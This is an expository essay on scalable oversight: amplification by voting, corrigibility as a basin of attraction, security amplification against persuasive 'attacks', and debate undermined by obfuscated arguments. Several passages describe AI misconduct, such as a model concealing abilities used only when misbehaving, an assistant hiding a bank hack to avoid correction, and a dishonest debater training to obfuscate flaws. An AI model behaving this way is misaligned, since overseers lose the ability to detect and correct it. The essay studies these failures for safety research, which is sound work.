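Suppose that a team of ten adds 5 points of ability and multiplies failures by 10, while a vote lowers ability by 2 points and divides failures by 4. Using base-10 logarithms, the left side is 5/1 = 5 and the right side is 2/0.60 = 3.3, so the condition holds. One vote per round isn't enough, because failures would still grow by a factor of 2.5. Two votes divide failures by 16, which more than offsets the factor of 10, and leave a net gain of 1 point of ability. If each vote lowers ability by 4 points instead, the right side is 6.6 and the condition fails. Two votes would then remove 8 points, more than the 5 the team adds.

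When voting squares the error, R is 1/(3ε), which grows as ε falls. A few rounds of capability amplification can then restore the lost ability, and for small enough ε the vote more than repairs the damage those rounds do to reliability. If R is constant, the condition is not guaranteed to hold. Christiano considered it quite plausible "but definitely not a sure thing". The condition also assumes that ability is a single quantity, which reliability amplification reduces and capability amplification can restore. If an insight takes a full day of uninterrupted thought, adding more agents may not make up for the hours spent on discussion.

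### Von Neumann's noisy gates

John von Neumann studied a similar problem in 1952, using circuits whose components randomly give the wrong output. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, describe his repair method, which alternates layers of computation with layers of three-input majority gates. The gates that do the voting are noisy too. If each input is wrong independently with probability a, and the gate flips its output with probability η, then the output is wrong with probability

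(1 − η)(3a² − 2a³) + η(1 − 3a² + 2a³).

With η = 1%, an input error of 10% falls to 3.7% after one gate and 1.4% after two, and eventually settles at 1.03%. With η = 20%, the same 10% rises to 22% and then 27%. The dividing line is η = 1/6. At or above it, a majority gate's output is always less reliable than its inputs, as long as those inputs are better than coin tosses.

Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that no formula (a tree-shaped circuit) made of three-input gates can beat this threshold. Above 1/6, such a circuit can't store even one bit indefinitely. Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs, with a threshold of 23% for five inputs.

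The 1/300 limit applies to agents' failures when the vote is perfect and each team has ten members, while the 1/6 limit applies to failures in the vote. Being below 1/6 is a modest achievement, since at 15% noise the error settles at 31%. That still counts as reliable in this literature because the output leans towards the right answer by a fixed amount. A closer comparison for the 1/300 limit is 0.73%, the noise level at which von Neumann showed that his full construction works, because that construction has to carry out a computation as well as preserve its result.

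In an oversight scheme, the agents do the voting, so their discussions act as noisy gates. The mathematics applies only if their failures are independent and the right answer is as easy to recognise as the value of a single bit.

### Failures that copies share

Voting can be very effective when those assumptions hold. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a long task into single steps and samples a language model repeatedly at each one until some answer leads by k votes. If each sample is independently wrong 10% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, a lead of eight votes gives about a 98% chance of completing a million steps without an error, using roughly ten samples per step.

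Independent sampling removes only the errors that vary from sample to sample. If a model gives the wrong answer to a particular question 60% of the time, a majority vote of three samples will be wrong 65% of the time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) finds that, with more samples from one model, voting accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Inputs that make every copy fail need security amplification instead.

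Shared failures also place a hard limit on the training loop. If a fraction s of failures affect all copies at once, the failure rate stays at or above sε however many copies vote, so R can't exceed 1/s. A team of ten multiplies small failure rates by ten, so the loop can shrink them only if fewer than a tenth of failures are shared. This is a demanding requirement because copies of one distilled model have the same training and weights.

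When votes are correlated, each extra vote adds less information than the last. By a standard formula, N votes with pairwise correlation κ carry about as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)κ) independent ones. At κ = 0.3, three votes are equivalent to 1.9 independent votes and ten to 2.7, and adding more can never bring the total above about 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) concludes that one should examine the agents' reasoning instead of just counting their answers.

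*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the resulting error floor in a model where one hidden factor affects all the voters. If each voter is wrong 10% of the time, even an unlimited committee is wrong about 3.5% of the time when the hidden correlation is 0.5, and 10% of the time, like a single voter, when the correlation is perfect. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a similar model to votes from 28 language models on four tasks, and uses it to choose how many votes a committee should require to accept something when wrongly accepting it does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. Requiring more votes can reduce the expected harm, but the shared errors remain.

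Using different models instead of copies gives limited help, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the right answer was usually among the votes, but the majority did not always select it. These were ordinary mistakes about law, not adversarial behaviour, and differences in ability between the models also made a simple majority vote less accurate.

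Deliberately choosing dissimilar models does not remove the problem either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares diverse groups of models with equally capable groups chosen without regard to diversity. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the number fell only from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, but there the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and gave slightly fewer correct answers.

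### Good answers that disagree and bad agents that persuade

Majority voting also requires good agents to agree. In Christiano's example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad answer, and each agent picks an answer at random. If agents with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting can't filter out the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

In mathematics the pattern is often the reverse. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* points out that wrong derivations can lead to many different answers while correct ones reach the same answer, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Planning a transit system is closer to Christiano's example, because competent planners may draw very different maps. Approval voting helps if the planners can recognize when one another's maps are good.

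The difficulty grows when a task takes many decisions. Suppose three agents each propose a first station as part of a private plan for the whole network. Once the group picks one proposal, only the agent who made it knows the rest of the plan. If that agent fails later, the other two can't take over. Christiano says the agents must therefore build a shared plan that any of them could continue. This takes more discussion, which raises Δ, and it assumes that the agents can put their plans into words.

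The remaining assumption is that the agents have roughly equal abilities. There is about a 3ε chance that at least one of three agents is bad. If a bad agent is far more capable than the others, it might persuade them every time, and the vote would then raise the failure rate from ε to 3ε. Even if the two good agents never accept its proposals, it can tip the choice between their proposals towards the one with a subtle flaw. Christiano thinks reliability amplification probably always requires roughly equal abilities. Even copies of one model may not meet this condition, because a model that usually behaves well could have abilities it uses only when it behaves badly.

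### Corrigibility as a basin of attraction

The analysis so far assumes that an agent is either benign or has failed. But values can also drift gradually, which makes it unclear when a small distortion becomes a failure. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) tries to justify the yes-or-no treatment. In his broad sense, an agent is corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, stay informed and keep control. He claims that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible over time, so that designers only need to reach a broad basin of attraction, a region from which the process returns to good outcomes by itself.

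Christiano starts from the fact that agents will generally prefer successors that share their own preferences. An agent that has learned a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will therefore pass the distortion on, and later agents may add to it. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path, rather than along a balance beam.

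The same reasoning applies to amplification. A large team's values may differ slightly from those of its members, but the team will try to correct the drift unless it has already stopped being corrigible as a result. Christiano also expects the key judgements to be easy to learn, since predicting that people don't want a machine to deceive them takes much less knowledge than predicting everything they value. He contrasts a corrigible agent with one that accepts correction only because doing so serves its own long-term goals. The second agent could become an opponent if its goals differed even slightly from the overseer's.

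In *Corrigibility*, Christiano calls the argument "not at all formal" and accepts that some small changes to a mind would knock it out of the basin. He also says that learned corrigibility can't by itself protect against failures of reliability, because those failures can affect the corrigibility too. The basin therefore can't replace reliability amplification. At best, it means that reliability amplification has to prevent only the rarer errors that stop an agent from accepting correction, rather than every small error.

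### Whether a team inherits its members' alignment

In his 2018 critique of amplification, Yudkowsky argues that a system of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned, so the scheme needs a further true premise to show that the whole is aligned. He compares it with the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for answering in Chinese. The whole system might understand Chinese even though the person does not, and alignment could likewise be true of the parts but not of the whole.

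Christiano replied that his case never relied on aligned parts making an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, or searching for whatever scores well. He hopes to start with weak agents that do no dangerous optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing any, and repeat. This supplies the further premise Yudkowsky asked for, but every method of combining agents must then avoid introducing dangerous optimisation.

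Yudkowsky doubted that useful combinations of aligned agents would stay aligned, because a large enough team might in effect search for outputs that its members approve of, and a powerful search of that kind would find ways to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation. He said they disagreed about whether difficult thinking can be broken into pieces without such optimisation.

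Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, but asked how fast that guarantee weakens as distillation becomes less exact. An imitation that is only somewhat less intelligent than the original might be safe, but one that people can't tell apart from the original might differ in any way they can't detect. His example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes, as requested, but also manipulates the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. Testing whether it solves the puzzle wouldn't reveal the transmissions.

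Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation, so he planned for a smarter overseer to inspect the new agent's reasoning and for training to search for situations in which the agent would behave badly. He said he would largely lose hope if convinced that either this kind of oversight or reliability was impossible. The inductive argument therefore depends on whether the amplified team can find flaws that distillation introduces.

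A commenter on a later discussion argued that good average performance doesn't guarantee that the team will detect a rare flaw in the agent it has just trained. Christiano proposed making inspection of the current agent about half of the team's training tasks, so that repeated failures at it would give the team a poor average. This helps if the team can learn to inspect agents well, but the proposal doesn't establish that it can.

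Yudkowsky also questions whether corrigibility is stable as intelligence grows. He compares a corrigible superintelligence to one that sincerely believes 51 is prime. Such a mind may be possible, but almost everything else it learns would push it to notice that 51 is 3 × 17. He thinks that deferring to people conflicts with capable reasoning in the same way. Christiano responded that an agent needs only to stay far from catastrophic actions, which might be much easier to learn than reproducing human judgement exactly. No decisive experiment supported either position.

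### Criticism from 2025 and 2026

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) accepts that developers can fix many problems by testing and correcting an almost corrigible system. Gillen expects this process to stall once it has fixed the flaws that tests reveal, leaving those that appear only in new conditions. He compares this to building a cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builders can find every leak, but for the ship to survive ten years of wear and an ocean storm, they also need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

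The conditions that expose an AI system's faults might arise after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. Gillen says the system may be no better than its developers at predicting what these activities will change. Training against a visible fault can also remove the symptom but leave the cause, so the developers lose their evidence of a problem.

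One commenter asked why the system couldn't notice its motives changing while it was still corrigible enough to warn people. Gillen agreed that this could sometimes happen, but thought many changes would be too quick, like realising that one no longer endorses a habit. The commenter replied that people often take years to change habits or lose a religious faith. Gillen called the religious comparison decent, so a basin might still work when changes are slow. The claim that this route is "near guaranteed to fail" rests on Gillen's attempts to list hidden flaws that would pass every test, and Gillen acknowledges that this exercise can exaggerate the risk.

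Max Harms, who proposed making corrigibility an AI system's only goal, relied on the same basin but has since become more pessimistic about it. Harms points out that two systems can behave similarly even if their designs are very different. An almost corrigible network might need a different architecture to become fully corrigible, and a change that large could move it out of the basin.

In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) rejects iterated amplification as too weak to matter much, but defends the idea of an agent that does what its overseer would approve of now. Someone who takes pride in honesty won't usually trick a friend they admire into thinking they're honest, because they imagine the friend's disapproval while still considering the trick. An AI system might similarly check each plan against a learned model of its overseer. It would need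 the model because no person could review the billions or trillions of plans involved. Byrnes warns that the model may diverge from the real overseer, and offers no solution. This arrangement can correct the divergence only if the real overseer can see it.

### What would have to decrease inside the basin

A basin argument requires a distance that shrinks. The natural candidate is the gap d between what an agent thinks its overseer wants and what the overseer actually wants. Christiano doesn't state it this way, but his argument requires that each agent build a successor with a smaller gap, apart from a limited amount of new error, and that the gap stay below some limit D, beyond which the agent no longer accepts correction.

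For example, suppose that each successor halves the gap it inherits and then adds 1 unit of new error. The gap settles at 2 units, which is safe if D is 10. But D may fall as agents become more capable, because a misunderstanding that is harmless in a weak assistant could lead a powerful one to resist correction. If D shrinks by 10% per round, it drops below 2 in the sixteenth round, and the agents leave the basin even though their gap never grew. A proof would have to compare d with D, and Christiano's argument gives a reason for d to fall but doesn't cover how D changes.

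Gillen's objection is about how to measure d. Suppose a system has 100 flaws that tests can reveal and 10 that they can't. In each round, developers deal with half of the remaining visible flaws, but one repair in five only hides the flaw. After seven rounds, less than one visible flaw remains on average, while hidden flaws have risen from 10 to about 30.

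## Security amplification: breaking questions into simpler ones

Voting helps when copies of an agent fail at different times, but some inputs mislead every copy. If an argument persuades one copy to sabotage the team, it will probably persuade the others too. Christiano uses the word "attack" for a message or series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. In October 2016, he proposed security amplification, which combines agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

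Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an attack, rather than by the share of inputs that are attacks. If one message in a trillion is an attack, a model that receives ordinary messages will almost never encounter one. But an adversary will look for one, and so, in effect, will any training process that searches for whatever earns a person's approval. Christiano wants each round of amplification to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack, because adding a fixed amount of difficulty per round would take far too many rounds. The method also has to work before anyone knows what the attack is, since the adversary may be smarter than the defenders. Even if it meets these requirements, it removes only the weaknesses that come from the human, not those that training introduces.

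### The descent argument

Christiano later argued that this might be possible. In his argument, each question has a complexity, and a group splits a question into simpler ones, then splits those, until it reaches foundational questions that are too simple to split. Let k₀ be the greatest complexity of any foundational question, and kₐ the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. The argument requires kₐ to be greater than k₀, so that every foundational question is safe.

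Suppose the group receives that simplest attack. Because its complexity is above k₀, the group can split it into pieces simpler than kₐ, none of which can be an attack. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than kₐ. The next round builds a group out of such groups, which raises the threshold again.

This argument has two progress measures. The complexity of the questions falls at every level, and the complexity of the simplest attack rises in every round.

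### Splitting a message that nobody reads whole

A person who reads the whole question to split it has already been exposed to the attack. Christiano's solution was meta-execution, in which agents work on a message without any of them seeing all of it. Each message consists of text and pointers to other messages or agents. An agent can follow a pointer, create another agent, send a message and see the reply, or finish by replying. For example, an agent might receive "the sentence with list of words [x]" and pass the pointer [x] along without following it. Other copies of the agent each look at one word and answer questions about it, and the group assembles the meaning from their answers.

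Christiano considers an agent that fails whenever it reads or thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, no copy has to see those three words together. A copy might still come up with the phrase while working, so the agents vary their behaviour at random to make any particular phrase unlikely. An attacker then has to get the agents to produce the phrase themselves, which should be much harder than typing it. Voting can deal with the occasional copy that produces the phrase by chance.

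The splitting can be spread over several rounds. One round might produce agents that handle a sentence by splitting it into words, and the next might use those agents to handle a thousand-word message one sentence at a time.

### When a subquestion is simpler

To define complexity, Christiano imagines asking someone to pick a question at random, using any method that isn't meant to do harm. The person might type random letters or ask about an event in their life. Half the time, they pick a random question, imagine how a group would answer it, and choose one of the subquestions that come up. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces question Q, its complexity is

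k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits.

Suppose that Q has a subquestion Q′, and that every question has N subquestions. Let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that lead to Q′, including Q itself. One way to produce Q′ is to pick any of these questions and then choose Q′ from its N subquestions, so

µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N.

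The 2 is there because the person uses this method only half the time. Q′ is simpler than Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q), and the inequality guarantees this whenever

µ(Q) / [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] < 1/(2N).

The left side is the chance that Q was the source, given that Q′ came from one of these questions. So a subquestion is simpler if you can't tell which question it came from.

With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32. Identifying one of 32 equally likely questions takes 5 bits, so each subquestion must discard slightly more than 5 bits about the original. Christiano's example is "When did [a] happen?", which could come from asking whether [a] caused the Great Depression or from asking whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If 100 equally likely questions lead to this subquestion, it discards 6.6 bits, and complexity falls by at least 1.6 bits. If only ten do, it discards 3.3 bits, and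 the inequality allows a rise of up to 1.7 bits.

Splitting a question into more pieces makes the condition stricter. With 1,024 subquestions, each would have to discard 11 bits. But the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, because a person might also think of a common subquestion directly.

If every split lowers complexity by at least one bit, each round raises the complexity of the simplest attack by at least one bit. This at least doubles the number of random questions an attacker would expect to try before finding that attack, which is the multiplicative growth Christiano wanted.

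### Five requirements

The argument needs five things:

1. A procedure for breaking questions down.
2. A suitable definition of complexity.
3. A reason to think that every question above k₀ breaks into strictly simpler pieces.
4. A reason to think that every question at or below k₀ is safe.
5. A reason to think that the group stays corrigible as long as all its members do.

Christiano's candidate for the first requirement was meta-execution. He proposed a definition for the second, but said of it, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use". He thought a better one would need a way of splitting questions that forms a small-set expander, a network in which every small set of points has many links leading out of it. The third requirement is also unproved without a settled definition. The calculation gives the amount of information a subquestion must discard, but doesn't show that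 people can always find subquestions that discard enough.

Christiano called the fifth requirement an important open question. Suppose a group first asks what the user wants, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. The group is now optimising an approximate description of the user's values, and the best plan by that description may involve stopping the user from interfering, even though both questions look harmless. Christiano would prefer the group to ask what it should do given its best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check with the user. Good intentions are not enough to choose the safer question, because people also have to understand the danger. In a large group, ideas may also spread because they are good at spreading, and eventually steer the group towards goals that none of its members chose.

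Christiano thought that people could test the fourth requirement. By his rough estimate, someone who generates a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about two million. He guessed that slightly more deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would make it easy to check the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He would be surprised if this turned up an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions containing no attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and wasn't sure where in between attacks would appear. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ two-word phrases, and reaching 10³⁰ takes phrases of seven or eight words. If each round made the simplest attack one bit more complex, going from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ would take about 73 rounds.

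Random testing can miss questions even at the lower level. A question with a probability of one in 10⁸ has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10⁸ random draws. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims for explanations that never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A random sample with no failures doesn't meet that standard, but checking every foundational question would. At most 10⁸ questions can have a probability of one in 10⁸ or higher, because probabilities add up to at most 1. Testing them all at 30 seconds each would take about 500 person-years, which is expensive but possible.

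### An argument that persuades at every level

Meta-execution can hide a dangerous phrase, but a group that evaluates an argument has to engage with its reasoning. The group can check whether each step follows from the ones before, rather than rely on a general impression. It can then review a record of that evaluation to check whether it justifies the conclusion.

If the group still accepts a bad argument, it may have misjudged a single step, which further amplification can break down. The harder case is an argument that persuades a person, then whoever reviews an outline of that person's reasoning, then whoever reviews an outline of the review, and so on. This argument is a fixed point, because another round leaves the verdict unchanged. It is also an obstruction, because finding an attack can never become harder than finding this argument. If its complexity is 60 bits, no number of rounds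 can raise the complexity of the simplest attack above 60 bits.

If the first four requirements hold, every person sees only safe questions. A persuasive fixed point can then succeed only if the group goes wrong even though each member answers sensibly, which would violate the fifth requirement.

Christiano found it hard to construct a plausible example of such an argument. He also wasn't sure that it would be a flaw, since people who still endorse their reasoning after so much scrutiny may be right. But they may share a false intuition that nobody can analyse further, and then they will accept any argument that uses it. Christiano suggests testing intuitions on many random variants of a case and treating each reaction as only one piece of evidence. This can expose an intuition that depends on the wording, but not one that is wrong in every variant.

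### Translation and the impoverished overseer

Some skills may be lost when a question is broken into simpler ones. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who discussed the scheme with Christiano at length, gave the example of translation. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence. If security requires that nobody read the whole sentence, the group loses the skill.

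Christiano proposed to split the task anyway and accept that the translations would get worse with each round. Eventually the group might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. In effect, this replaces the original person with an impoverished overseer who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

Such an overseer may still be universal, meaning that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily sophisticated. A universal group could relearn French from dictionaries, translated texts and human translators, then store the results for later use. To interpret "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still", it might try splitting the sentence at each of the ten gaps between words. For each split, it would ask what the two parts could mean and which combinations of meanings are plausible, and it could check its guesses against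 a large collection of text.

A billion questions would fit in a lookup table, so universality is in effect the claim that enough lookups in a fixed table can produce reasoning of any sophistication. Christiano didn't prove this. He thought that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core of reasoning that people understand, and that otherwise it will use a messier one learned from humans.

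Christiano found some encouragement in a game about images, since recognising a cat also seems to require seeing the whole picture. Two debaters make claims about an image, such as "this is a cat because its ears are pointed", and defend them with simpler claims about lines and angles. The judge may look at only one pixel on which they disagree. After playing three rounds, he believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. These informal rounds are some evidence, though slim, that a group may be able to replace an intuitive skill with explicit reasoning.

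Dai's larger worry was that being helpful might resemble translation, because people draw on a lot of unspoken knowledge to work out what someone means or would object to. An overseer who sees only fragments might take requests too literally without noticing. Learning from other people would bring back the original problem, because long exchanges could corrupt the overseer and short ones might not convey enough.

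Christiano replied that the core need not understand people well at first, as long as it avoids incorrigible behaviour and becomes more competent through amplification. If an assistant is asked to make money and hacks a bank because it doesn't realise the user would object, Christiano calls this a failure of competence. Hiding the hack to avoid being corrected would be incorrigible. This distinction reduces what has to be preserved when questions are split, but it also means that a secure system could still make serious mistakes.

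Dai also pointed out that recovering a lost skill might be harder than the skill itself. A neural network can learn translation from pairs of sentences, whereas a group that reasons explicitly may first have to master linguistics. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on iterated amplification, because each round has to produce something that the next model can learn.

### What became of meta-execution

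Christiano built a demonstration of meta-execution and spent part of a summer experimenting with it in a programming project, and this made him more optimistic. He later added a note to his original proposal saying that the basic approach to security still seemed plausible but meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own. A reader who later searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" or "meta-execution" found only one passing reference in three years. Someone replied with much the same doubt as Yudkowsky, comparing the approach to a bureaucracy built from well-behaved agents.

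Christiano kept the idea of restricting what people see. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he tries to define what it means for a question-answering system A to understand everything that a simpler computation C understands. Roughly, an observer who learns what both believe should always adopt A's beliefs. If A puts the chance of rain at 70% and C at 20%, the observer should also put it at 70%. A family of systems is universal if, for every computation C, it includes a system that passes this test against any beliefs one could reasonably attribute to C.

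This definition is hard to satisfy with an impoverished overseer. An observer who knows French has no reason to defer to a group that no longer knows it, so the group isn't universal to that observer. We could judge the group from the standpoint of someone who lacks the same knowledge, but then we need a reason to think that this standpoint is good enough to keep people safe. Christiano thinks this is "probably OK", but worries that it may beg the question.

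*Towards formalizing universality* also considers debates with a human judge, and again limits which inputs the judge sees. Christiano warns that this restriction may not be enough for security, because a team can behave badly on unusual inputs even if none of its members sees anything unusual.

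## Recursive debate and the obfuscated arguments that break it

Meta-execution tries to answer every subquestion in a tree. A debate follows only one path, from the original claim down to a small one that the judge can check, and relies on the opponent to choose a path that leads to an error. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that this works when the debaters have unlimited computing power. Experiments with people over the next two years suggested that it can fail when the debaters' computing power is limited, because a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

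### How a weak judge can decide hard questions

In the proof, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without help, this judge can answer only questions in the class P. If one debater can offer a proof, the judge can also answer questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If the debaters can take a polynomial number of turns, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

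The proof relies on a standard theorem that turns any PSPACE problem into a game with polynomially many moves. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, and whoever is right has a winning strategy. The debaters play the game, and the judge only has to do a quick check at the end to see who won.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to 26. She says there are 15 below 50, which is true, and 11 from 50 to 99, where there are only 10. Bob disputes the second number, so Alice has to split that range too, and so on.

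| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 |
| 75–87 | 3 | 2 |
| 75–81 | 2 | 1 |
| 75–78 | 1 | 0 |
| 77–78 | 1 | 0 |
| 77 | 1 | 0 |

After seven splits, Alice is claiming that 77 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 7 × 11.

At every level, if Alice's total is false, at least one of the two counts that add up to it must also be false, and Bob moves the debate to that count. Each split halves the range, so the debate eventually reaches a false claim about a single number, which can be checked. If Alice's total is true, she can give true counts all the way down, and Bob has nothing to attack. The size of the range works like a potential function because it falls at every level while the disputed claim stays false, though Irving and colleagues don't describe it that way. For numbers of up to 100 bits, the debate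 needs only 100 splits to cover about 10³⁰ candidates.

The same method can check a long computer simulation. Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains an error, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. But this works only if every false result depends on at least one false step, which may not be true when the simulation involves randomness. Suppose a simulation includes 100 coin tosses and Alice says they all landed heads. Each toss is plausible, so Bob has no step to challenge, but the probability of the whole sequence is about 1 in 10³⁰. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the guarantee in theory, though Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game.

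### How little the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem limits the judge's computing time but doesn't minimise how much of the debate the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict. They prove that the problems a judge can decide by inspecting on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice for each question length.

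In the proof, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the whole computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, as a circuit of simple logic gates with a value for each gate. Next, Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge only has to read that gate's number, its output and its two inputs. If the circuit has m gates, that is log₂(m) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion.

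No method can do much better, because a judge who reads k bits can visit fewer than 2^k different positions, even if each answer determines where to look next. So if the verdict depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge needs to read about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of about 20 bits for a question of that length, but their construction needs more if the judge's computation is large, for example about 43 bits for a trillion gates. Letting the judge choose positions at random saves at most a few bits.

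On these numbers, human oversight seems to take little effort. But it depends on Bob naming the right gate, because a judge who reads one gate out of a billion learns nothing about the others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and leave open whether the result holds without this assumption.

### When the opponent has to guess

*AI safety via debate* assumes that Bob can work out which of Alice's subclaims is false, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that Bob may need far more computation to find a flawed subproblem than Alice needs to create it.

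*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of the problem. Alice splits a claim into q subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which one. Bob picks the false subclaim with probability 1/q. If he picks a true one, Alice can defend it honestly from then on, and the judge will never see the error. After d levels, the debate is still about a false claim with probability 1/q^d.

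If each claim splits into ten subclaims over three levels, there are 1,000 small claims at the bottom, and Bob reaches the false one once in 1,000 debates. In the other 999, the judge checks a true claim and rewards Alice for a false conclusion. Bob would need about 700 debates for an even chance of exposing the error once. Training on the judge's verdicts would teach Alice to obfuscate and Bob to stop objecting.

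Bob may have some idea where the error is, but this helps him less as the debate gets deeper. The table shows how often he reaches the error if he picks the false subclaim with the same probability at every level.

| Chance of picking the false subclaim | 1 level | 3 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.00000001% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
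| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The theorem of 2018 is the case where the chance is 100%, and only then does the depth of the debate make no difference.

### The prime-factor example

Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people at OpenAI, and in *Debate update* (2020) they used RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. Fast methods such as the Miller–Rabin test can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. No known method can find the factors of a number like this in a reasonable time, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

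Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and makes two subclaims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. She chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is equally likely to be on either side. (For simplicity, we ignore the larger of the two factors.) Bob has run the Miller–Rabin test, so he knows that one of her subclaims is false, but he doesn't know which. Whichever he picks, Alice splits that range in the same way.

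It takes roughly a thousand splits to get down to a single number, so Bob's chance of following the factor all the way by guessing is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If he could reliably pick the right side each time, he would find the factor and could break the encryption. With a small number such as 8,633, the logic of the debate is the same, but Bob needs far less computation because he can divide by every number up to 92 and find 89.

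Bob can also present a proof that the Miller–Rabin test correctly identifies composite numbers. But Alice can reply that the proof contains an error she can't find, which is just what Bob said about her argument. A judge who checks a few claims at random will probably find no error in either, because every claim in Bob's proof is true and so is almost every claim in Alice's argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could explain that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so Alice's failure to find one counts against her. A commenter asked why the judge couldn't check the whole proof, which is short enough for that. The example shows that two debaters can know an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is, but a more dangerous obfuscated argument would look like an honest one.

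Even the prime-counting debate can fail if the debaters can count exactly only in small ranges and have to estimate in larger ones. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a case like this in *Writeup*. Suppose both debaters know that a large range contains 1,000 primes, but Alice claims 1,008. She estimates the number in each half and adjusts the estimates to add up to 1,008, which puts about 4 extra primes in each half. The next split puts about 2 extra in each quarter, and so on. Bob's own estimates are too rough to reveal these differences. If the debate ends in one of 1,024 small ranges, and eight of Alice's final counts are too high by one, Bob has less than a 1% chance of reaching a wrong count by guessing.

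### Debates between people

*Writeup* describes debates from the second half of 2019. Two people who understood physics well stood in for advanced AI systems, and someone who knew much less acted as the judge. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading the debate for at most ten minutes.

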